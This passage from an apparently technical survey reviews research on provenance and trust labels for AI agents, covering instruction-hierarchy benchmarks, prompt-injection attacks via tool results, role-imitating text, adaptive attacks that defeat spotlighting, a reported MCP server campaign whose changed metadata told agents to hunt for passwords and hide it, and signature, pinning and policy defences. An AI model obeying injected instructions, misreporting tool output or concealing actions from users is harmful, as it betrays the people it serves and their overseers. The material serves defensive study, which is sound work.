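A host needs the model to understand labels if it writes them into the context, but not if it checks them in its own code. The three views disagree about how labels in the context affect the model. The first is that they have no effect. The second is that they shift the model's average behaviour, so that it follows outside text less often. The third is that they bind, so that the model ignores instructions in outside text even when an attacker tries to get around the label. Recent experiments clearly show that labels shift average behaviour. None shows that a label in the prompt binds under attack, and the hardest attack tests so far suggest that such labels do not.

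### Position, role and label

Most benchmarks of the instruction hierarchy test whether a model follows the higher-ranked source when sources conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that this test does not separate three possible causes. A system message comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so its position, role or label could explain why a model obeys or ignores it.

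To separate them, the researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give instructions that no single reply can satisfy. The wording of each instruction stays fixed, and only its delivery changes. In one scenario, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different way of writing field names. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. A program scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

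When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first one 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration, but only 23 to 63% of the time when the lines arrived in separate messages. A model can therefore follow one instruction in a benchmark that puts both in one message and the other in an agent that receives them separately.

When an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later one, most models followed the operator's less than half the time. Qwen 3 models followed it in 6 to 17% of conflicts and Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42%, but the two gpt-oss models did so in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system, developer and user messages, which may explain the difference, although the families also differ in chat format. Part of the difference also comes from leaving out replies in which gpt-oss did nothing. With those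 included, the two gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction in 35% and 51% of replies.

To test the effect of the role alone, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's instruction either in the real system message or as user text under a line that named the operator as its source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system role did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison did not isolate the role, because the chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so changing the role moved the instruction relative to those definitions. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the drop did not appear in any configuration.

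Another experiment tested something closer to an integrity label with a stated rule. Each instruction carried a number from 1 to 6, and the prompt explained that the lower number takes priority. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B chose the right one 95% of the time with reasoning on and 76% with reasoning off. But some replies acted on neither instruction, and if these count as failures, the data rule out 95% reliability for every configuration, even with only two levels.

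These instructions simply conflict, and nobody wrote them to deceive the model. The results show that many models do not give the operator's text priority by default.

### The same statement under different labels

The most direct way to test whether a model acts on a trust label is to change only the label. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next tool call and the call's arguments. Each task contains enough authorised evidence to determine the right choice. The researchers then added a statement favouring a different choice, which they labelled as trusted and current in one version and as untrusted and external in the other. A policy in the prompt explained which sources the agent may base its choice on.

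They first measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer. If the answer consists of m tokens and the model gives the t-th one probability qₜ, the score is

v = Σₜ [log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ)]

The competing statement lowered this score by 2.08 when marked as trusted and by 1.10 when marked as untrusted. Marking it as untrusted therefore removed about half of its influence.

The same pattern appears in what the models did. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices out of 1,350 for each model.

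| Model | No competing statement | Marked trusted | Marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5 | 31.7 | 28.1 |
| All five | 6.7 | 12.2 | 9.5 |

The "untrusted" label removed most of the damage for Llama but almost none for Qwen3-30B. A developer could not have predicted this difference from model size.

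The policy in the prompt, which explained the labels, also mattered. Without it, the overall error rates were 15.9% for statements marked as trusted and 14.9% for those marked as untrusted, so the label alone made a difference of about one percentage point. Adding the policy cut Mistral's errors on untrusted statements from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help DeepSeek. When a protocol delivers a field such as `untrustedContentHint`, the host therefore still has to explain the field to the model.

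A model can also answer correctly while still being influenced by information that the label should have made it ignore. In one task, the user authorises two bags for a flight, but an old preference on file is for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference too, it chose two again. They found this pattern in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. Because they chose tasks likely to provoke such errors, the rate does not show how common the errors are in practice. Their label was also a line of text in the prompt, not a field that came with a real tool result.

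Ordinary labels that don't indicate trust can have much larger effects. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a false claim about the answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and repeated each claim under different headings. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model adopted the false answer.

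| Model | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 95.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.6 | 74.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.4 | 85.4 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly when no false claim was added. The heading "Reference:", which a developer might well put above a retrieved document, raised the rate at which it adopted the false answer to 80.2%. Llama adopted the false answer 88.4% of the time under the invented label "Zorple:", more often than under "Instruction:", so a label's effect need not come from its meaning.

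These shifts are far larger than those in the agent tasks, probably because the model could copy the claim. On arithmetic problems, where it had to work out the answer, adoption fell close to zero. Zhu and colleagues also put one label inside another, which resembles a host wrapping text that already contains a label. With GPT-5.5, adoption was 11.0% with "Example:" alone, 5.8% with "Example:" around "Instruction:", and 28.2% with "Example:" around "Reference:". The outer label mostly kept its effect, although text inside it could weaken that effect. Zhu and colleagues did not search for wording that would weaken it further, and they tested false claims, not commands.

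### When the tag and the style disagree

Ye and colleagues studied how much role tags influence four open-weight models' internal representation of who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the numbers the model computes for each token. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from differences the tags caused.

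The researchers next applied the probes to 200 real conversations. The probes classified users' messages as user text when the messages had the correct tag. When the researchers put the same messages under the tool tag, the probes still assigned them a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. The probes' classifications mostly followed the style of the text when it conflicted with the tag.

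The probes' readings predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the request stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the probes rated least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group rated most like it. In a separate test on six OpenAI models, an attack whose text imitated a more trusted role succeeded in 60% of cases overall, and in 17% to over 80% of cases for individual models. The same models had complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests when the researchers sent them plainly or with standard jailbreaks. Rewriting the text to remove the imitation, while keeping its argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

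Tags can still influence models. Laddha and colleagues, whose experiments also included both gpt-oss models, found that the role had a strong effect when the operator's instruction came last. Models followed that instruction in 88% of conflicts when it was a developer message and in 54 to 63% when it was labelled user text. The wording was the same in both versions, so no difference in style counteracted the tag. Together, the results suggest that a tag can guide a model when the text gives no contrary signal. In an injection, however, the attacker writes the text and can include such a signal.

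The probe results may also explain the effects of position. The later a passage appeared, the less strongly the probes identified it as system text, and inserting new system tags did not change this. This is consistent with the finding that models followed the second of two conflicting lines in a system message only 11 to 36% of the time. However, linear probes show only part of what a model computes. The four models also had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may track roles better.

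### Obeying the operator and resisting a tool result

Vendors often measure whether a model follows its system message when the user contradicts it. The GitHub attack depended instead on whether the model followed the user's request when a tool result contradicted it. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured both in *IH-BENCHMARK*, running 32 model configurations five times each. Of the benchmark's 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 contain a conflict, and the rest check that the model can do the task without one. In some scenarios, an agent calls simulated tools for coding, retail or health support, and one tool returns text containing an instruction that the user never gave.

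The models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases on average, and the user over the tool result in 69.6%. Individual models differed much more:

| Model | System over user (%) | User over tool result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4 | 5.4 |

Across all 32 configurations, the two scores have a correlation of 0.83, so a model that obeys its operator better usually resists tool results better as well. Individual models can still differ. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 score almost the same on obeying the operator but nearly 39 points apart on resisting tool results, so a developer who builds an agent has to test that resistance directly.

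The benchmark also compared system messages that had no warning about tool results, a short statement that tool output is untrusted, or a detailed account of prompt injection. Average resistance was 63.4%, 69.3% and 76.2%, respectively. The gain varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. Resistance also depended on how the injected text was presented. Without a warning, average resistance was 14.8 points lower against the hardest of four fixed presentations than against the easiest. With the detailed warning, the difference was 7.9 points.

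A policy engine cannot repair distorted summaries, and the case for relying on models to deal with them is weakened by how often models followed injected instructions to alter their answers. Models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information and 77.7% of attempts to trigger an unauthorised action. They resisted only 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what a tool had returned, and 49.8% of attempts to change the format or language of the answer. Training may have concentrated on dangerous actions, which would explain part of the gap.

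Models that ignored the injection usually still did the user's task rather than refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 such replies, 79% fully completed the task and another 17% largely did. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score is therefore a real achievement, but the scenarios were fixed and nobody adjusted them to that model.

### Noticing, ranking and carrying out

A model can break the hierarchy for different reasons, and a better label would help with only some of them. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the work into noticing the relevant instructions, ranking them, and producing a reply that carries out the result. If I is the set of instructions in the context, the ones that still apply are

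A = {i ∈ I : no higher-ranked j ∈ I conflicts with i}

A label can supply the rank of each instruction, but it can't settle what belongs in I, because that depends on the task. Suppose an email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the same question, with the same label, becomes a request for information that the system message may forbid the agent to share.

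The researchers tested three models that write out their reasoning: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. Each model received conflicting system and user messages, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the later user message. When a reply broke the hierarchy, another model read the written reasoning and identified the first step that went wrong. Written reasoning is useful evidence but not a complete record of what the model computed.

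Longer conversations generally led to more failures, and the kind of failure also changed. When Qwen3.6 failed on rules about the form of the answer and the two conflicting instructions were close together, it had mostly noticed both but ranked them wrongly. With more text between them, it increasingly failed to mention the system's rule at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety rules mainly at the last step, when writing the answer. In one example, the system message banned a secret code from the reply, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the rule that the code must not appear, but its answer contained the code. A label could not have prevented this failure, because the model had already recognised the rule and its priority.

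Models may also detect a conflict between instructions but fail to handle it. In a test with Gemma, the system message allowed only English and the user asked for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% with one exchange between the two instructions to zero with eight. Yet when researchers asked the same model whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, its answers were almost perfect at every conversation length. They therefore had a second copy of the model check each draft reply and send it back if it broke a rule. Across three models, including GPT-5.3, this removed 81 to 99% of failures on rules about the form of the answer.

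### Average and adversarial robustness

All the percentages from fixed test sets are averages over inputs that somebody chose in advance. An attacker does not draw from that set. If s(x) is the probability that input x makes the model misbehave, and D is the set of test inputs, the two quantities are

- average failure = mean of s(x) over all x in D
- worst-case failure = maximum of s(x) over every x the attacker could write

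A label can lower the first by a large amount and leave the second where it was. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from repetition. If each independent attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a label halves the chance per attempt from 2% to 1%, roughly the proportion by which the untrusted marker reduced the influence of a competing statement. The attacker then needs 69 attempts instead of 35 for a better-than-even chance. The extra attempts are a real burden if the attacker must send each one by hand, but only a small one if the process can be automated.

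Attackers who adapt succeed more often than this formula predicts, because they learn from each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has ample computing power. Its automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

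Two of the defences resemble the labels discussed here. Spotlighting, which marks text in the prompt, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. On the same benchmark, 2% of standard attacks and 96% of adaptive ones succeeded against a model trained to resist injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompt-based defences and those that worked without them. This suggests that the marks stopped familiar attacks but did not give the model a general way to recognise outside text.

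These figures may not predict results in every application. The spotlighting they describe uses special delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues themselves advise against, so the result does not cover marks at random positions or encoded text. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant once may also get no feedback and no second try. However, Ye and colleagues report a 60% success rate from submitting each text only once, without revising it.

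Newer models and defences act on labels more reliably, but they still fail in some cases. Kariyappa and Suh tested their self-checks against an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times. On GPT-5.3, the better check cut successful attacks by 45%, compared with an 86% reduction in failures on fixed conflicts. The two figures come from different test sets, so adaptation explains only part of the difference. Paid human attackers still succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini-R on about one task in nine. The design by Zhang and colleagues that builds origin into the model's computation resisted adaptive attacks better, but mainly by keeping the model from reading untrusted text.

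## Whether a label can be believed

Enforcement outside the model works only if the labels are right. MCP's maintainers warn that a server's labels may be deliberately false. Labels can also fail because the server changes after the user has approved it, an honest developer misjudges the content, or the label is missing.

The usual remedies each cover only some failures. They are signatures, review by a person, a cautious default for missing labels, and pinning, which means saving a copy of a server's metadata at approval and comparing later versions with it.

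| Failure | Signature | Pinning | Review | Cautious default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server's developer lies | Identifies who signed the lie | Preserves the lie | Helps if the reviewer reads the code or tests the tool thoroughly | No help, because the label is present |
| The server changes after approval | Helps only if whoever made the change lacks the key | Catches changed metadata, but not changed code behind the same metadata | Helps if someone repeats it after each change | Helps if the host treats a changed tool as unapproved |
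| An honest developer misjudges the content | No help | Preserves the mistake | The best remedy | Helps only if an unsure developer leaves the field blank |
| The label is missing | Can reveal that someone removed a signed label in transit | Reveals a label that disappears after approval | Lets the reviewer add the label | Prevents harm at the cost of more interruptions |

### Missing and mistaken labels

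Missing labels are common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers. Of the 194 that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Overall, 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no annotations. In an earlier, hand-picked sample, 41.5% of tools had none, so studies of selected servers may make labels look more common than they are.

Because servers annotated either everything or nothing, a missing hint probably means that the developer did not use annotations, and it is weak evidence about the particular tool. A host that follows MCP's cautious defaults would treat well over half of these tools as able to destroy data and reach the outside world, including many that only read a file.

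Honest mistakes are harder to count, because someone has to compare each label with what the tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) made a similar comparison for tools' written descriptions. It found that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. One plausible innocent cause is a missing comment. The official Python library can generate a tool's description from a comment in the code, and if the programmer leaves the comment out, the tool has no description. The study did not check the four hints, and its count does not separate mistakes from deception. But developers who describe a tool wrongly will probably also get some of its labels wrong.

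For example, a developer might mark a calendar tool as closed-world because the calendar belongs to the company, forgetting that outsiders can send invitations. A signature would prove that the developer chose this value, and pinning would keep it from changing. A reviewer would find the error by asking who can write to the calendar.

### Tools that change after approval

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), an August 2026 report from Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, describes a campaign that relied on changing a server's metadata after people had begun to use it. On 10 August, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Most would have added a server called productivity-suite to the project's MCP configuration. The server offered to format and summarise text, and its descriptions were harmless at first. After some ordinary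 use, it returned new metadata that directed the user's agent to look for passwords and keys and to conceal this from the user.

When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, nobody had merged any of them through GitHub's merge function. Their recipients or the sender had closed 19, and four were still open. Pillar named no victims, and it observed the changed metadata in its own controlled test. The case therefore shows that someone tried this in public, but not that it worked.

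A short trial of the tools would have found nothing wrong. Fogel advises clients to save a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval and to ask for approval again if the definition changes.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a free tool that does something similar. It sits between the host and the server and works on the principle of trust on first use:

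1. When the user installs a server, the tool blocks all its features and withholds its descriptions from the model.
2. The user reads the server's instructions and the descriptions of its tools and their parameters, then approves them. The tool saves a copy.
3. If a description or parameter later changes, the tool blocks the affected tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

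A pin would have caught the changed tool descriptions in the Deadbugz case. The server also delivered hostile text through MCP's prompts, ready-made texts that a server offers to the host, so a pin has to cover prompts as well.

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, published no measurements, but it warns that users will stop reading the changes carefully if servers change often. It recommends that organisations with such servers have security engineers review changes centrally. Pinning also gives no protection if the user approves a server that is malicious from the start.

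A server's code can change while its metadata stays the same. Fogel describes a counterfeit package for the email service Postmark that gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy outgoing emails. If the update did not change the tool's description, comparing descriptions would not have revealed it. Pinning is also unsuitable for labels on individual results, such as those in SEP-1913, because they are supposed to vary between calls.

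### A correctly signed email

Signatures look like a stronger remedy because nobody can forge one without the secret key. If m is a message, σ its signature and pk the public key of the supposed signer, then

Verify(pk, m, σ) = true

means that someone with the use of the matching secret key signed exactly m. It does not identify the person who used the key or show why they signed.

Suppose an attacker takes over the email account of Priya, the colleague in Microsoft's inbox example, and sends an email asking Alex to pay an attached invoice today and to reply with the draft budget, which Priya is allowed to see. Company policy is to trust email from colleagues.

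1. The company's mail server signs the email because it came from an account that had logged in correctly.
2. Alex's host checks the signature, which is valid. It labels the email as coming from Priya, trusted, and readable by Alex and Priya.
3. The agent asks to pay the invoice. The integrity rule allows the payment because everything in the context is trusted.
4. The agent asks to send Priya the budget. The confidentiality rule allows this because she is a permitted reader. The attacker reads the budget in her mailbox.

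| Question | What the signature establishes | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Did the email come from Priya's account? | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone alter it in transit? | No | No |
| Did Priya write it? | Nothing | No |
| Is it safe to act on? | Nothing | No |

The signature and the policy engine both worked correctly. The error was in the company's policy, which treated the account as if it were the person and treated the person's emails as safe instructions.

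If the host labelled all email as untrusted, whoever signed it, the payment would need Alex's approval. That would not protect the budget, because the reader set still includes Priya, and the attacker controls her account. Alex would have to notice that something was wrong, or the company would have to discover the takeover and lock the account. The signature still prevents anyone without access to the account from forging Priya's address.

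The same weakness affects GitHub's integrity filter, which treats text by a project's collaborators as approved. If an attacker takes over a collaborator's account, an injection posted from that account passes the filter.

In a similar case in software publishing, attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid signatures on 11 May 2026 under the name of TanStack, a group of programming libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's legitimate build process and took the credential that the process used to sign its output. (SLSA is a framework for recording and checking how software was built.) The signed records correctly named TanStack's repository and build workflow, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

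The SLSA project argues that its stricter level, which requires builds to be isolated from each other and from the signing keys, would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the point applies to labels too. A signed label is only as reliable as the process that produces it, because an attacker who can influence that process does not need to forge a signature.

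### Signing the text in a context

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, applies signatures to the separate pieces of a prompt. The application wraps each piece in a tag with its type, source, time and trust rating. It then signs a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the content C and this metadata M together:

σ = Sign(secret key, H(C ‖ M))

A gateway checks the signatures and rejects the prompt if one is invalid. The model cannot check signatures itself, so the application instructs it to follow only text with a "trusted" rating.

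Peh, of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated restaurant reviews, half of which contained a command, such as to output a rating of 100. The attack succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts with plain prompts and in none of 300 with the signed tags and instructions.

The plain prompts had no tags, signatures or security instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three. The signatures can hardly explain the result, because these attacks did not forge a tag, so the gateway had nothing to reject. The improvement more likely came from the visible tags and the instructions, as in spotlighting. The attacks were also not adapted to the defence.

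Peh tested the signatures with one forged tag, which the gateway rejected. But an application that assembles the whole prompt can stop forged tags without signatures, by neutralising them in incoming text. Signatures are more useful when one organisation rates a text and another puts it into the prompt, because the second can check that nobody changed the rating on the way.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signatures to a whole chain of requests. When an agent turns a user's request into a smaller one, such as a search, the new request contains signed records of the request it came from and of the user's original request. Its permissions can only become narrower:

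- allowed resources = those that the earlier request, the tool and the organisation all allow
- denied resources = everything that any of them denies

The system also keeps a hash chain, in which each new hash depends on the one before:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ signature on the request ‖ result)

If someone later inserts a false entry into the conversation, such as a claim that the user is an administrator, the hashes in the chain no longer match. The chain cannot detect a hostile GitHub issue that a tool fetched, because the issue is the true result of an authorised request.

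The signatures on requests have a similar limit. The agent signs each new request with its own key, so if an injection causes the model to search for passwords, the agent can still give that request a valid signature. Only a policy that denies access to the passwords would stop it. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their design does not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and that its biggest limitation is still the need to write complete policies.

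Rajagopalan and Rao claim to have detected every attack in six categories without false alarms. However, they show one representative attack per category, give no number of trials, and postpone the full evaluation until a journal or conference accepts the paper. The perfect score also does not come from cryptography alone, because they rely on a model to detect attacks that reword a forbidden request. The model scores how far a request has drifted from the original, and they class this check as advisory. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends, and Rao works at ROOST.tools.

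### Vouching for a server

A host can also check a server before accepting any labels from it, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes. The paper is by Alfredo Metere of Enclawed, the company that ships the system. In this design, a server publishes a short signed statement of its identity and the level of sensitive data it may handle. The host checks that the signature matches a key on a fixed list of trusted keys, that the key has not expired, and that its owner may vouch for the stated level. If the statement lists permitted addresses, the host also checks that the server is at one of them.

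Metere used a language model to generate 27,025 altered tool names and 14,378 forged statements, and the host's gate rejected them all. The gate accepts only exact names and valid signatures, so these rejections follow almost directly from its design. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it showed that an earlier version accepted a genuine statement presented from a different address, which led Metere to add the check on addresses.

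None of this tests whether an admitted server labels its data correctly. The paper leaves other controls to handle misbehaviour within permitted tools, and a separate monitor to detect later changes to a tool. Few servers have published such statements so far. Google's Gmail server, which prompted the project, has not, so Enclawed relies on its own signed configuration for that server.

Hardware can provide evidence about the software that checks the labels. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, a gateway that runs inside a protected area of a processor. The processor signs a record of which code and policy it loaded, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the gateway's operator. The record does not show that the policy is good, and it does not yet cover the tool server's response. Siddique proposes to keep the software open while a commercial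 authority vouches for the evidence, and acknowledges that this could concentrate trust in a few companies.

### Trust between servers

Checking servers one by one leaves open what happens once their results share a context. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, examined this in an early version of MCP and identified three weaknesses:

- **No proof of capabilities.** A server declares what it can do, and the client has no independent way to verify the declaration.
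- **No proof of origin in sampling.** When a server requests text from the host's model, it can give its own message the "user" role. Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, the three hosts they examined, did not show users the difference.
- **Implicit trust between servers.** The results of one server can influence calls to another.

The July 2026 revision did not fix the weakness between servers. It removed the opening exchange in which servers declared their capabilities, as Siddique notes, but it did not add proof that a server's claims are true. It also deprecated sampling, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the feature will remain fully functional in every version released within a year, so existing hosts may still be exposed.

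Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. They compared MCP with direct function calls that used the same tools and attack texts. They also tested AttestMCP, their proposed extension to MCP, which adds signed certificates for a server's capabilities, authenticated messages, an origin tag on sampling requests, and a requirement that the user approve data flows between servers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

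| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | 31.2 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4 | 52.1 | 14.2 |
| One server influencing another | 19.7 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
| Sampling | not applicable | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Overall | 26.4 | 52.8 | 12.4 |

The paper reports that MCP increases attack success by 23 to 41%, but the differences in its table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. It attributes the largest increase to the lack of isolation between servers. This does not explain why the same injection would succeed more often through a single MCP server than through a direct call, so the general claim that MCP amplifies attacks needs replication.

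The finding about several servers is more plausible. Attacks succeeded 58.4% of the time when one of two servers was hostile, and 78.3% of the time when one of five was. Telling the model in the system prompt never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

The results for AttestMCP do not separate the effects of its signatures and its approval prompts. A certificate could not detect an injection in content that an honest server retrieved, so the prompts probably account for much of the fall from 47.8% to 18.4%. Maloyan and Namiot assume that users read these prompts carefully, and they did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

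The paper reports that 8.7% of attacks across servers succeed under AttestMCP, which is also hard to reconcile with its other results. By default, AttestMCP asks the user about data flows between servers, and in a separate comparison that setting let 31.7% of attacks through. The 8.7% matches the result for banning these flows completely, but under that ban agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation.

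## What enforced labels cost in usefulness

In one test, Maloyan and Namiot banned all data flows between servers, which stopped agents from completing many of their tasks. A total ban is a crude rule, but enforcing any label will sometimes block actions the user wanted. How much usefulness is lost depends largely on how quickly restrictive labels spread through a session.

A session's label can tighten with each new document but never loosens automatically. Security researchers call this label creep. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that it sets in quickly with language models, which read documents from many sources at once.

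### One private item among ten

Suppose a developer asks an agent to search GitHub for reports of a crash and post a summary in a public repository. The search returns nine public issues and one private issue. GitHub's server treats the text of every issue as untrusted, so the label for the whole list is

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

The policy that would have stopped the GitHub attack of May 2025 forbids an agent with this context from posting publicly for the rest of the session. The agent can't even post a summary that draws only on the nine public issues. Longer lists are more likely to trigger this restriction. If each issue independently has a one in twenty chance of being private, a list of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one private issue, and a list of thirty has a 79% chance.

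GitHub could label each issue separately, but the issues would still enter the context together. According to *Package ifc*, GitHub's documentation of the labelling code, separate labels would help only if the enforcement software could split a result and send its items to different places.

Even a trivial lookup can cause label creep. GitHub labels the user's own profile as private because it includes the number of private repositories. If an agent looks up its user's name and then reads a stranger's public issue, its context becomes (untrusted, private). The same policy then stops the agent from replying to the issue, although the repository count may be the only private information in its context.

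### Tasks completed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their agent that hides untrusted text from the planning model, on the 97 user tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark and compared it with a basic agent that reads every tool result directly. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o without any attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
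| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper emphasises that FIDES beat the basic agent by 8 points on average when both had to obey the policies, and by 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. A developer deciding whether to enforce labels at all needs to compare FIDES with checks to the basic agent without them. By that comparison, average completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 84% to 61% with o1. With the checks on, no injection in the benchmark got past the policies.

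The loss in usefulness has two parts, and a better model reduces only one of them. Hiding the text lowered the score by 24 points with GPT-4o, which often mixed up the variables that stood for it, but by only 6 points with o1. The policy checks then lowered it by another 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1.

In many of the blocked tasks, the agent had to read untrusted text to find out what to do. Such tasks make up 44% of the banking set and 43% of the Slack set, but at most 10% of the other two. In several banking tasks, for example, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment. Improving the model would not prevent this, because the policy is working as intended. In the travel tasks, the policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so the checks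 do not reduce the number of tasks the basic agent completes.

The scores also depend partly on luck. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The policy allowed the change because the agent judged by the amounts, which were trusted, and never read the untrusted descriptions.

There is less evidence for CaMeL, which writes its whole plan in advance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, puts the loss in the original FIDES and CaMeL papers at up to 30%. CaMeL also needs more detailed tool descriptions. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure, but CaMeL has to write the code for reading a result before it has seen one, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not specify that structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several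 agents, reports that CaMeL needed full descriptions of every tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. It describes writing these as a modest job that has to be done once for each set of tools.

Enforcement also takes extra computation, mainly for the model calls that handle hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that a task with GPT-4o cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents with a basic agent that tracks labels and 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES. The number of turns, a rough guide to waiting time, was 3 to 4.5 with the basic agent and 4 to 8 with FIDES. The researchers had not tried to make FIDES efficient.

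GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how much usefulness a model from late 2026 would lose. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that a language model kept revising based on which ones succeeded. It used five models, including the old GPT-4o-mini. Most of the defences either considerably reduced usefulness or were insecure, although some that restrict the agent's actions from outside held up.

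Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a text contained, without naming an action. These requests are close to the tasks that FIDES blocks most. Much of the usefulness lost to enforcement therefore comes from blocking requests that would be dangerous without it.

### Asking instead of blocking

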